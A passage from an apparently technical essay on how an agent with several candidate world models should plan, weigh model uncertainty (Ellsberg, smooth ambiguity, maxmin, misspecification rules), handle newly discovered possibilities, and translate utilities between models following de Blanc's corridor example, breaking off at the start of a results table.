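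*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the models as well. Its agent, AIQI, uses a mixture of rules that predict its total future reward directly from its history and next action. Kim and Lee prove that if the mixture includes the correct rule, AIQI eventually acts as well as the best policy, to within any margin the designer chooses. AIQI needs no model of the environment because it observes its rewards and can learn to predict them, which de Blanc's agent can't do.

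### What merging costs

Updating the mixture for the corridor takes very little computation. Veness and colleagues note that, for any finite list of models, the update time grows only in proportion to the number of models. Planning is much harder. A planner that checks every possible future has to consider every combination of action and reading at each step. The corridor has two actions and three readings, so looking ten steps ahead means following 6¹⁰ branches, or about 60 million. A single corridor would have just as many branches, but merging the models makes planning harder because the planner must find actions that suit several models at once.

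Bovy and colleagues measured the extra difficulty on RockSample, a test problem in which a robot on a grid must find the rocks worth sampling. They looked for the policy with the best worst-case result across the models, so they needed no prior. On a 3 × 3 grid with one good rock out of two, solving the models together took about twice as long as solving each one separately. With one good rock out of three it took about 18 times as long, and with one out of four about 65 times.

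The theoretical results are somewhat better. Brice and colleagues prove that worst-case planning over several hidden-state models, for a fixed number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly not in a moderate amount of time. Planning with one such model is also PSPACE-complete, so using several doesn't put the problem in a harder class. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always compute the exact answer, even for one model.

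Merging candidate models into one can make an easy planning problem hard. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study which kinds of model keep their special structure after merging in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. If every candidate is deterministic, as both corridors are, the merged model is deterministic too, and worst-case planning over the candidates stays in the same complexity class as planning for one of them. But merging models with fully visible states can produce a model whose state is only partly visible. An agent that can read its cell number off the wall has no state uncertainty in either corridor, but in the merged model it still can't see how long the corridor is. A planner can solve a single fully visible model efficiently, but the paper shows that worst-case planning is PSPACE-hard for several that differ only in their state labels.

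In Bayes-adaptive problems, the number of hyper-states grows with the length of the plan. In the four-cell corridor with the unreliable motor, ten attempted steps allow up to 66 combinations of α and β, which gives up to 264 hyper-states. If every state and action has its own unknown probability, the total soon becomes unmanageable. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) also allows hidden physical states and uses a countably infinite state space.

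Guez and colleagues get round part of this by sampling. For each simulated future, their planner draws one model from the agent's current beliefs and treats it as true until the simulation ends, which avoids updating the beliefs at every simulated step. They prove that the results converge on the best policy as the number of simulations grows. On a standard maze, the method earned an average reward of 965, against 818 for the best of the earlier methods they list. So a programmer who treats the choice of model as part of the state may still find it useful to handle the models separately in the code. *VariBASed* (2026) uses large neural networks to approximate both the beliefs and the policy, since computing either exactly is usually impractical.

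AIXI can't run on any computer, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the "big crux" of the theory. Hutter designed a limited version that considers only programs up to length *l* and gives each one time *t*, but its running time is of the order of *t* · 2^*l*. When *l* is 100 bits, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰. Veness and colleagues replaced the mixture over all programs with a much smaller one that they could update quickly. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that the resulting agent learned to play simple games, including TicTacToe and Pacman, without being told the rules.

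### The five states without a utility

All these methods have a source of utility for every state or history they consider. Guez and colleagues give a hyper-state the reward of its physical state, which works because all their candidate models share the same physical states. In Bovy and colleagues' work, each of the disagreeing experts supplies a complete reward function. AIXI receives its rewards along with its observations.

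De Blanc's programmer has given utilities only to the four short cells. After the first "neither", 6/11 of the agent's probability is on states with no utility. Let *u*₁ to *u*₅ be the missing utilities of the five long cells. Looking one step ahead, the agent gets

EU(right) = 5/22 + (2/11)(*u*₃ + *u*₄ + *u*₅)

EU(left) = (2/11)(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃).

The 5/22 is the chance that a step right takes the agent to the right end of the short corridor. Going right is better exactly when *u*₁ + *u*₂ is less than *u*₄ + *u*₅ + 1.25. If the right end of the long corridor is worth 1 and its other cells 0, as de Blanc thinks most plausible, the agent goes right. If the left end is worth 2 and the other cells 0, it goes left.

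Two agents with these different utilities could have the same nine-state model and always make the same forecasts. They couldn't learn from any reading which utilities were correct, because the readings depend only on the state. The split between models and states therefore matters for utility but not for prediction, so a designer who only needs predictions can drop it whenever the computation allows.

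## Whether a rational agent should weigh the two differently

An agent that merges its models makes the same forecasts as one that keeps them separate, but it might still need to separate them to choose well. To set aside the problem of missing utilities, suppose again that all nine cells have utilities, with 1 for the right end of either corridor and 0 elsewhere. A step right then has the same expected utility, 0.5, for an agent that is unsure only whether it is in cell 2 or cell 3 and for an agent that is unsure only how long the corridor is. May the second agent rationally value that step less than the first because its uncertainty is about the model?

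### The argument for reduction

Standard expected utility theory implies that it may not. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a probability for each model.
2. Each model gives a probability for every outcome of every action.
3. Only the outcomes matter to the agent.
4. The agent may multiply the probability of a model by the probability of an outcome under that model, and add up the products across models, without changing how good the action is.

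If all four premises are true, the agent can rank its actions by their reduced distributions, which each give one probability per outcome. Both steps to the right have the same reduced distribution, so they are equally good. Decision theorists call a two-stage gamble a compound lottery, and the last premise the reduction of compound lotteries.

Reduction discards information, as the earlier comparison of a fair coin with one of unknown bias showed. Defenders of reduction accept this but hold that the lost information is irrelevant to a single choice.

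An example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 makes this hard to accept. There are two urns of black and white balls. You know that exactly half the balls in one urn are black, but you know nothing about the mixture in the other. Hill (2018) reports in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the debate, that people tend to prefer betting on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability distribution fits this pattern. If you prefer the known urn when black wins, your probability of black in the unknown urn must be below 1/2. If you also prefer it when white wins, your probability of white must be below 1/2, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. The pattern is a case of ambiguity aversion, and anyone who thinks it reasonable has to give up one of the premises.

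### What it means for only outcomes to matter

The third premise can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, which Marinacci calls consequentialism, two actions are equally good if they lead to the same consequence in every state. Ellsberg's bettors can agree with this. Bets on the known and unknown urns pay out in different states, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

The argument needs the stronger reading, on which the agent cares only about how probable each outcome is. That is much closer to what Ellsberg's bettors deny. Redescribing the outcomes, so that "winning on an urn I had counted" is better than "winning on an urn I knew nothing about", would make the premise true but leave it without content, because one could then excuse almost any pattern of choice by describing the outcomes suitably.

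### A different attitude to each layer

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives up the fourth premise. The agent still has a probability for each model and works out an expected utility within each one. But before averaging across models, it applies a function φ to each expected utility:

V(*a*) = Σₘ P(*m*) × φ(EUₘ(*a*)).

If φ is a straight line, the agent ranks actions by ordinary expected utility. If φ rises ever more slowly, like a square root, the agent is averse to ambiguity, because differences between the models in an action's expected utility lower the action's value.

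Suppose for simplicity that utility equals money, and that a bet pays 100 if the coin of unknown bias lands heads. If biases of 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely, the expected payoff is 90 under one model and 10 under the other. The square roots of these payoffs are about 9.49 and 3.16, which average 6.32. Squaring that average gives the bet's value in money, 40. The same bet on a coin known to be fair has an expected payoff of 50 under its only model, so it is worth 50. The agent would give up to 10 to bet on the fair coin instead, although the reduced probability of heads is 1/2 for both coins.

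How much the agent gives up depends on φ. If φ is a logarithm instead of a square root, the bet on the doubtful coin is worth 30, and if φ(*x*) = −1/*x*, it is worth 18, although the probabilities of the two models are the same in each case. According to Hill, one of the model's attractions is that the prior represents what the agent believes, while φ represents how much it dislikes this kind of uncertainty.

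The corridor shows a weakness in the square-root rule. For the agent that knows there are four cells, a step right has expected utility 0.5 within its only model, so the rule values it at 0.5. For the agent that doesn't know the length, the step has utility 1 in the short corridor and 0 in the long one. The average of √1 and √0 is 0.5, which squares to 0.25, so doubt about the model halves the value of the step.

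But a designer could also redescribe the first agent's doubt about its cell as doubt between two models. The rule would then value its step at 0.25 as well, half the previous value, even though the agent's probabilities are the same. This happens because, as Marinacci notes, only the attitude to model uncertainty counts when no model leaves any doubt about the state. An economist can accept this when describing a person who already has a particular set of models in mind. It is a more serious problem for someone designing an agent, because the agent's choices then depend on how the designer divides uncertainty between models and states.

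Hill reports another criticism, that the smooth model gives the right choice but arguably for the wrong reason. Preferring the known urn seemed justified because you had better evidence about it, and evidence is a matter of belief. The smooth model represents belief with ordinary probabilities and instead explains the preference by φ, which represents a taste.

### Having no probabilities for the models

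The first premise is easy to question if the agent has no basis for saying how likely each model is. Abraham Wald's 1950 rule doesn't need these probabilities. For each action, the agent calculates the expected utility under whichever model it considers is worst for that action, then chooses the action with the highest result. The bet on the doubtful coin is then worth 10, because the chance of heads could be as low as 0.1, and the bet on the fair coin is still worth 50.

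Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule in 1989, in which the agent values each act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. If the agent thinks the probability of the favourable bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet is worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 42. The rule also explains why many people prefer to bet on the known urn in Ellsberg's example. If the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet of one unit on either colour is worth 0.3, against 0.5 for the known urn.

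Choosing the set is difficult. If you know nothing about the unknown urn, it seems natural to allow every chance of black from 0 to 1. But the worst case is then 0, so you would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which seems far too cautious. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 avoids this problem, but it goes beyond the evidence, and it is unclear whether you chose it because you believe the urn is fairly even or because you can tolerate some uncertainty. Hill argues that the set of distributions mixes belief with taste in a way that the smooth model doesn't. This matters when different people are responsible for each, as when climate scientists supply the facts for a policy and the public supplies the values.

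Hill proposes letting the agent's set of probabilities depend on the stakes. The agent holds some probability judgements with more confidence than others, and the more it stands to lose, the more confident it must be in a judgement before relying on it. It might use a probability range of 0.4 to 0.6 for a bet of one euro and 0.2 to 0.8 for a bet of a thousand.

An agent can also leave some actions unranked. Under a unanimity rule, it prefers one action to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in its set. Few people object to the preferences this rule yields, but it may not yield many. If the agent has no probabilities for the two biases, it can't rank the doubtful coin against the fair one, because the doubtful coin is worth 90 under one bias and 10 under the other, while the fair coin is worth 50.

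### Doubting every model on the list

The second premise takes each model's probabilities at face value. In practice, most models are simplifications, and the agent may suspect that none of them is quite right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a rule for this situation. The agent starts with a set *Q* of models that it has positive reasons to consider, such as scientific theories. It also considers every other probability distribution *p*, but adds a penalty that depends on how far *p* is from the nearest model in *Q*. The value of an action is the lowest total:

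V(*a*) = minₚ [EUₚ(*a*) + min over *q* in *Q* of *c*(*p*, *q*)].

A convenient penalty *c* is λ times the relative entropy of *p* from *q*, Σ *p*(*s*) ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)), where λ is a positive number. The relative entropy is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The following figures are for the doubtful coin with λ = 100, at some of the distributions near the worse model.

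| Chance of heads considered | Expected payoff | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (in *Q*) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.039 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The bet is worth 6.5, the lowest total, compared with 10 under Wald's rule. The value is lower because the agent fears that even the worse model may be too optimistic, though the penalty stops the agent from assuming that the coin never lands heads. A larger λ means less fear, and as λ grows without limit the value returns to 10. Wald's rule is therefore the special case in which the agent doesn't know which model is correct but doesn't fear that all of them are wrong.

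Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about two rankings. In the first, one action beats another only if it does so under every model in *Q*, after allowing for possible errors in each. This leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranking determines the agent's choices, so it has to cover every pair. An axiom called caution connects them: unless the first ranking favours an uncertain action over a sure payoff, the agent takes the sure payoff. This axiom makes the rule use the worst case, and a designer who finds it too conservative can drop it.

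Without it, the agent can put a prior on the models in *Q* and average the penalised values. But if none of the models is correct, it is unclear what a model's prior probability means. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that it is the probability that the model is the best approximation in the set. This interpretation also makes sense of the first premise of the reduction argument for an agent that trusts none of its models.

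Averaging can make the agent prefer the doubtful coin to the fair one, the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. With λ = 100, fear of error lowers the value of the bet on the doubtful coin from 90 to about 84 under the better model and from 10 to 6.5 under the worse one, which average to about 45. If the agent distrusts its model of the fair coin to the same degree, the value of that bet falls from 50 to 38. The instruction to "be careful when you are unsure of the model" is therefore ambiguous, because an agent that dislikes disagreement between its models and one that dislikes errors within them can make opposite choices.

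### How people choose

Economists have tested whether ambiguity aversion comes from a failure to multiply out the probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, gave people bets on four urns, each with ten balls that could be red or black:

- Urn 1 had five balls of each colour.
- Urn 2 had an unknown mixture.
- For urn 3, a ticket drawn from a bag numbered 0 to 10 fixed the number of red balls.
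- Urn 4 was equally likely to be all red or all black.

Each person picked a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars per urn for 104 people and 20 dollars for another 38.

Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a chance of 1/2 once you combine the probabilities from each stage, so someone who reduces compound lotteries should ask the same price for all three. Someone neutral to ambiguity should ask the same price for urns 1 and 2. Of the 142 people, 23 met the first condition, 28 met the second, and 22 met both. If the two conditions were unrelated, we would expect only four or five people to meet both.

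Most of the others followed one of two patterns, about equally common. Some valued urn 1 above urn 3 and urn 3 above urn 4. Applying the square-root rule to the known odds of the first stage gives the same ranking, with values of $1.00, $0.83 and $0.50 for a $2 prize. Others gave urns 1 and 4 the same value and urn 3 a different one, which fits Uzi Segal's theory that people distort the probabilities at each stage. Halevy concluded that a theory describing ambiguity aversion should also explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries.

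Later experiments weaken the case that ambiguity aversion is just bad arithmetic. *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity* (Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, 2015) found a much weaker link between attitudes to ambiguity and reducing compound risks. Most of the ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound risks, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were not neutral to ambiguity. That quarter all came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain their choices. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, most subjects reduced compound probabilities when these were objective and simple enough. Attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely linked to compound uncertainty when its second layer was subjective.

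Aydogan and colleagues used their decks of cards to separate dislike of two-stage gambles from dislike of unknown probabilities. In their main experiment, 125 students chose between sure amounts and a €20 bet on the colour of a card. In one condition, the experimenters drew the deck from a pile containing two types of deck in equal numbers. In another, the pile contained the same two types in unknown proportions. Both bets had two stages, but only the first had known odds. On average, students would pay 8.4% of the expected payoff (about €0.84) to avoid the unknown proportions. They would pay another 5.3% (about €0.53) to be sure the pile contained no other types of deck.

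The researchers then repeated the experiment with 84 actuaries and other risk professionals for a prize of €200, though they paid only one in ten participants. The results supported the same distinction, and it is hard to attribute the actuaries' choices to unfamiliarity with probability. An online experiment with 740 students, each of whom saw only one of the three two-stage conditions, also supported the distinction.

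These experiments show how people choose, but they don't settle how people should choose, since even skilled people can share a mistake. The preferences also vary. Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, suggest replacing "rational" with "prudent", because there are several rival sets of axioms for choice under uncertainty. That seems a fair description of the field, but a designer must still decide which kind of prudence to build.

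### Changing plans and paying to avoid information

The main objection to these rules concerns agents that make more than one decision. Another of Ellsberg's urns, which holds 90 balls, illustrates it. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or green in unknown proportions. An agent that uses Wald's rule and allows every possible proportion has a ticket that pays 100 if the next ball is black. It may extend the ticket to one more colour.

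The agent plans to add green, because the ticket then wins on exactly 60 balls and is worth 66.7. If the agent added red instead, the ticket might win on as few as 30 balls, so it would be worth 33.3.

Now someone draws the ball and, before the agent chooses, offers to reveal for free whether it is black. If it is black, the agent wins whichever colour it adds. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, depending on how many green balls there are, and the chance of green is between 0 and 2/3. The worst cases are now 33.3 for red and 0 for green, so the agent adds red, contrary to its plan.

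This is dynamic inconsistency, and it makes free information harmful. If the agent foresees the switch, it knows that accepting the information amounts to holding a ticket on red and black, worth 33.3, when it could have one worth 66.7, so it would pay up to 33.3 not to be told. A square-root agent that thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all green makes the same switch and would pay about 4.5 to stay ignorant. An ordinary expected utility maximiser that updates its probabilities correctly never pays to avoid information, because it expects to do at least as well by using it as by ignoring it.

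The switch is possible because the agent violates what Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Both extended tickets pay 100 on black, so whether black pays should make no difference to the choice between red and green. But it does for this agent, which would bet on red if it didn't have the original ticket.

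The agent could avoid the switch by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues deliberately set the problem aside by treating their investment example as a single commitment at the first date. An artificial agent may find commitment easier than a person, since it can compute a policy once and then run it. But after hearing "not black", it has to add green, even though it would choose red if it applied its rule afresh.

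Another repair is to enlarge the set of distributions until the plan and the later choice agree. Here the agent would have to combine every possible chance of black with every possible chance of red among the remaining balls. This would make it consistent, but it would have to consider possibilities it knows to be false, such as all 90 balls being red when only 30 are.

The unanimity rule keeps the sure-thing principle and avoids the reversal. The better extension depends on which possible urn is the actual one, so the agent never forms a preference that could reverse. It still has to choose a colour, and the rule doesn't determine which. Some philosophers think rationality places no further constraint on the choice in such cases.

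Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite replied more directly in 2009. Hill reports their view that being able to respond to the quality of evidence may be worth more than consistency over time. How worthwhile that trade-off is depends on where the agent's probabilities come from. If its designer has solid grounds for giving each corridor a probability of 1/2, the agent gains little from extra caution and may accept a loss to avoid a useful sensor reading. The case for caution is much stronger if the designer chose 1/2 only because they had to put some number in the formula.

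## Models the agent had not thought of

A merged model contains only the models that its designer listed in advance. Suppose the agent thinks the corridor is equally likely to have four cells or five, and knows that it starts at the left end. The corridor actually has four cells and a side door in the third, and the agent's third step takes it through that door into a closet. The closet has a wall on its right, so the sensor reads "right end". That reading had probability 1 under the four-cell model and 0 under the five-cell model, so the agent becomes certain that it has reached its goal in short 4. None of the nine states describes where the agent is, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

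If the door led to a long passage instead, the agent would keep reading "neither". After its fourth step every state would have probability 0, and the updating rule would fail as it does in a corridor with six cells. The agent could notice the failure, but it would have no state to move its probability to. Penalising a model for possible misspecification doesn't help, because it changes the probabilities of the listed states without adding new states.

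*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the term "realizability" for the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment some probability. Without this assumption, an agent can still predict almost as well as the best model on its list, but its estimates of hidden variables may be bad. For example, the readings of the agent in the closet fit the four-cell model perfectly, but the agent is wrong about its location, which its utility depends on.

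### Adding possibilities to the list

Bayesian updating can rule out states or change their probabilities, but it can't add new ones. Economists who study how people come to consider new possibilities call this growing awareness. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct the list of states from the acts an agent can perform and the consequences it can imagine. Each state specifies one consequence for each act.

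If the acts are stepping left and stepping right, and the consequences are "at the right end" and "elsewhere in the corridor", there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering the closet adds a third consequence, which makes 3² = 9 states. Discovering a new act, such as knocking on the wall, splits each of the original four states in two, which makes 2³ = 8. An agent can also find that an act has a consequence it had thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, not knowing that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

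Listing every combination of act and consequence at the start does not rule out surprises, because the list covers only the acts and consequences that went into it, as Schipper (2016) points out in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*. He uses Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls to show how much an omission can matter. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue". No probabilities for the three colours can explain both preferences. Suppose a participant thinks there are 30 balls of each colour, but suspects that the urn also holds one brown ball, which would win the two popular bets and lose the other two. With a prize of $100, the bet on red is worth about $34 against $33 for green, and "green or blue" is worth about $67 against $66 for "red or blue". An expected utility maximiser would then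 make the typical choices, and an analyst who left out the brown ball would wrongly call those choices irrational.

### Keeping the old ratios

When an agent adds a possibility, it has to take some probability from the old ones. Karni and Vierø's rule is to take it proportionally. If *s* and *s′* are old states, P is the old distribution and P′ the new one, then

P′(*s*) / P′(*s′*) = P(*s*) / P(*s′*).

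Suppose the agent has probability 5/11 on the short corridor and 6/11 on the long one, as it did after the first "neither" in the earlier example. It then thinks of a third model, a corridor with a closet, and gives it probability 0.34. It splits the remaining 0.66 in the same 5 to 6 ratio, so the short corridor gets 0.30 and the long one 0.36. If the agent later rules out the closet, ordinary updating restores 5/11 and 6/11. Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism because it runs Bayesian updating backwards.

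They derive it from assumptions about preferences. One is that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as it did before. Another is that when two acts have the same result as each other in each new state, the agent ranks them by their results in the old states, again as before. The old distribution and the new one, restricted to the old states, then represent the same preferences. Only one distribution can represent those preferences, so the two must be the same once the new one is rescaled to add up to 1.

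The rule doesn't determine the 0.34. The agent could have given the closet 0.01 or 0.9 and still kept the ratio. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply the prior either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a designer still needs a way to choose the number.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, examine whether Bayesian learning's conservatism extends to new possibilities, so that becoming aware of one leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. A well-known counterexample involves a surprise party. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You give probability 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to their being just friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they are planning your birthday party. You now give 0.4 to an affair, 0.5 to friends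 planning a party and 0.1 to friends with no such plan. The odds of an affair against friendship have fallen from 4:1 to 2:3, which seems reasonable but breaks the rule that they should stay the same.

One could defend the rule by saying that your old possibility was really "friends with no party", since the odds of an affair against that are still 4 to 1. So whether the example refutes reverse Bayesianism depends on which new possibility counts as the old one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples by dividing the change into two stages. The agent first revises the set of possibilities it is aware of, and then extends its probabilities to the new set. This seems right, and it means an agent with a new model has to work out how the old states relate to the new ones before applying any rule about ratios.

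Others have relaxed the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that the agent had thought possible. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its prior and keeps several others in reserve. Discovering a new possibility can make it switch to another prior, so the ratios may change abruptly even though the agent updates each prior by reverse Bayesianism.

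### What happens to the utilities

In Karni and Vierø's theorem, the new utility function agrees with the old one on every consequence the agent already knew about, up to the usual choice of scale. The theorem does not constrain the utility of a new consequence. Let *w* be the utility of being in the closet. If a step right leads to the right end with probability 0.4, to the closet with probability 0.2 and to another cell otherwise, its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.2*w*. A step left leads only to other cells, so its expected utility is 0. Going right is better if *w* is above −2 and worse if it is below, and the agent's earlier preferences are compatible with either.

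This gap matters less in economics, where the theory starts from a person's preferences. Someone who discovers a new disease soon has a view about catching it, and an economist can infer a utility from that person's choices. A designer can't do this with de Blanc's agent, because it has no preferences about the closet until someone gives it a utility function that covers the closet.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows more kinds of change. His agent may overlook some outcomes entirely and lump others together, and both its list of outcomes and its list of states can vary with the context. From six axioms modelled on Savage's, he proves that the agent maximises expected utility in every context and that three rules connect the contexts:

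- Utilities of outcomes that appear in both contexts change only by multiplying them all by one positive number and adding another number to them all.
- Probabilities of events that appear in both contexts keep their ratios.
- Enough events, such as the tosses of a fair coin, have the same probability whatever else the agent has in mind.

The rule about utilities doesn't guarantee a single fixed scale. For example, an agent could consider only three outcomes at a time and always give the one at the left end utility 0.

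| Outcomes considered | Middle | Closet | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| left end, middle, right end | 1 | – | 2 |
| left end, middle, closet | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| left end, closet, right end | – | 0.5 | 1 |

Any two contexts share only two outcomes, and the agent ranks those the same way in both, so it obeys the rule. But the right end is worth 2 in one context and 1 in another, and rescaling can't remove this difference without creating one in the value of the middle or the closet. The problem doesn't arise if the agent only adds outcomes and never forgets, splits or merges any, because each new scale can then match the previous one on all the old outcomes.

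Splitting an outcome is more relevant to the corridor. Suppose "at the right end" was worth 1, and the agent now distinguishes the right end of a four-cell corridor from the right end of a five-cell one. The old outcome is no longer on the list, so Dietrich's three rules don't determine what its parts are worth. He also describes a stricter, "classical" agent, for which the utility of a coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its parts. If the two right ends are equally probable, their utilities must average 1, but they could be 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 3 and −1. Dietrich doubts that the classical agent is realistic, since an agent able to weigh the finer outcomes should have been able to conceive of them already.

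Even this weak constraint applies only if the designer treats the end of the long corridor as part of the old outcome. If the designer treats it as a new outcome, like the closet, its utility can be any number.

### A state for everything else

A defender of merging could add one more state, "something else", to cover whatever the designer left out. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) develops a version of this by adding a consequence meaning "none of the above", to which the agent can assign both a probability and a utility. The utility is high if the agent is excited by the unknown and low if the agent is afraid of it.

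They illustrate it with a choice between two routes from Spain to India. The familiar route around Africa gets you there with probability 0.7 and otherwise sinks you. Sailing west gets you there with probability 0.3, sinks you with probability 0.3, and leads to something you can't describe with probability 0.4. If India is worth 1, drowning 0 and the unknown *w*, the familiar route is worth 0.7 and the western route 0.3 + 0.4*w*. The western route is better only if *w* is above 1, so you should sail west only if you value the unknown more than India.

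In the corridor, the catch-all becomes a tenth state. Suppose it starts with probability 0.05 and the two corridors share the rest equally. The designer must also decide which readings the catch-all predicts, although "something else" implies none in particular. Suppose it gives each reading probability 1/3 at every step. In the long passage, the agent's fourth "neither" reading rules out both corridors and moves all the probability to the catch-all, so the updating rule no longer fails. But in the closet, the catch-all gives the three readings together a probability of 1/27, so the agent is still 99.6% sure that it is in short 4.

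An agent that has moved all its probability to the catch-all expects each reading with probability 1/3 for ever. It has no reason to prefer a step left or a step right, because both have expected utility *w*. It also has to assign *w* to a closet, a fire and the right end of a six-cell corridor, the last of which de Blanc would presumably count as success. If *w* is above 1, the agent would rather be in a situation its models don't cover than reach its goal, and if *w* is below 0, it will avoid anything unfamiliar.

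To set the catch-all's probability, Karni and Vierø cite a rule of the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. After *N* observations of *t* known species, the probability that the next observation is of a new species is 1/(*N* + *t* + 1). An agent that has made 96 observations and met three kinds of place would give a probability of 1/100 to meeting a fourth kind next. The rule doesn't give a utility for the new species. For that, they describe a model by Alon in which the agent adds a state where each act has its worst possible consequence. This derives a utility from the old ones, but it is a precaution, and learning what is behind the side door wouldn't change it.

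Discovering what the unknown was doesn't settle its value either. When a new consequence gets a name, Karni and Vierø's axioms preserve the utilities of the consequences that already had names, but they don't connect the new consequence's value to the value the agent had given to "none of the above". The axioms therefore allow a sailor who was excited about the unknown to hate America once he discovers it.

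### A prior over every computable model

The more ambitious reply is to use a universal prior, such as the one behind AIXI's mixture, which gives some probability to every environment that a program can simulate. These environments include corridors with closets, side passages or six cells, so the agent never has to add them.

The prior works well for prediction. Suppose the program for a corridor with a closet is 40 bits long, and forecasting errors are measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The agent's total loss then exceeds that program's by at most 40 bits, however long the agent runs. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of bound holds against any computable predictor, even if the world itself isn't computable. But the existing results about how well AIXI acts assume that the true environment is on the list.

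That assumption fails for a world that contains the agent. AIXI isn't computable, but every environment in its prior is, so none of them contains AIXI. Agents with limited computing power have a similar problem. Hutter's bounded version of AIXI runs for far longer than it allows any program it considers to run. A program that simulated a world containing this agent would have to reproduce the agent's computation, so it would run out of time unless there were a faster way to do that computation.

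A partial solution is to give agents a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with such an oracle can reason about one another as ordinary parts of the environment, but *Embedded Agency* notes that they still need unlimited processing power.

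For de Blanc's agent, a larger list also leaves more models without utilities, because the universal prior includes infinitely many models and his programmer assigned utilities in only one. Even a program that predicts the same readings as the four-cell model may have no cell 4. It could store the agent's past moves instead of the agent's position and calculate each reading from those. The programmer gave cell 4 a utility of 1, but that doesn't determine which of this program's states should have a utility of 1.

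## Keeping the split: translating utilities from one model to another

De Blanc's own method keeps the models separate. For each new model, the agent works out which old states each new state corresponds to, then bases the new state's utility on them. In the corridor, this supplies the five missing utilities without anyone deciding what the fifth cell is worth.

### Two maps that let each model imitate the other

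A translation map φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. It is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one, and every column adds up to 1. The utility of a new state *s′* is an average of the old utilities, weighted by its column:

U′(*s′*) = Σₛ φ(*s* | *s′*) U(*s*).

De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states would change nothing. The map should pair each state with its counterpart if the two models have exactly the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same. He thought the second case was the relevant one, because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

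To measure how well a map does this, he adds a second map, ψ, from the old states to the new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) The agent can then use either model to simulate the other. To predict a step right in the five-cell corridor, for example, it translates its cell into the four-cell model, takes the step there and translates the result back. This prediction should match the one the five-cell model gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should give the right sensor readings.

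De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is another name for relative entropy. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new transition matrices for action *x*, let A₀ and A₁ be the observation matrices, and let D(P ‖ Q) be the sum of the divergences between matching columns of P and Q. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

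(The paper's formula has an extra factor in each sensor term, so the matrices can't be multiplied. This version follows the paper's description in words.) In a deterministic corridor, each column contributes −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the imitation gives to what really happens. This contribution is 0 when *q* is 1, about 0.69 when *q* is 1/2, and infinite when *q* is 0.

### The corridor result

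De Blanc searched for the minimum by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The first four rows below give the best φ from ten runs. The last two rows apply this φ to his original goal and to one that values each old cell more than the one before.

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
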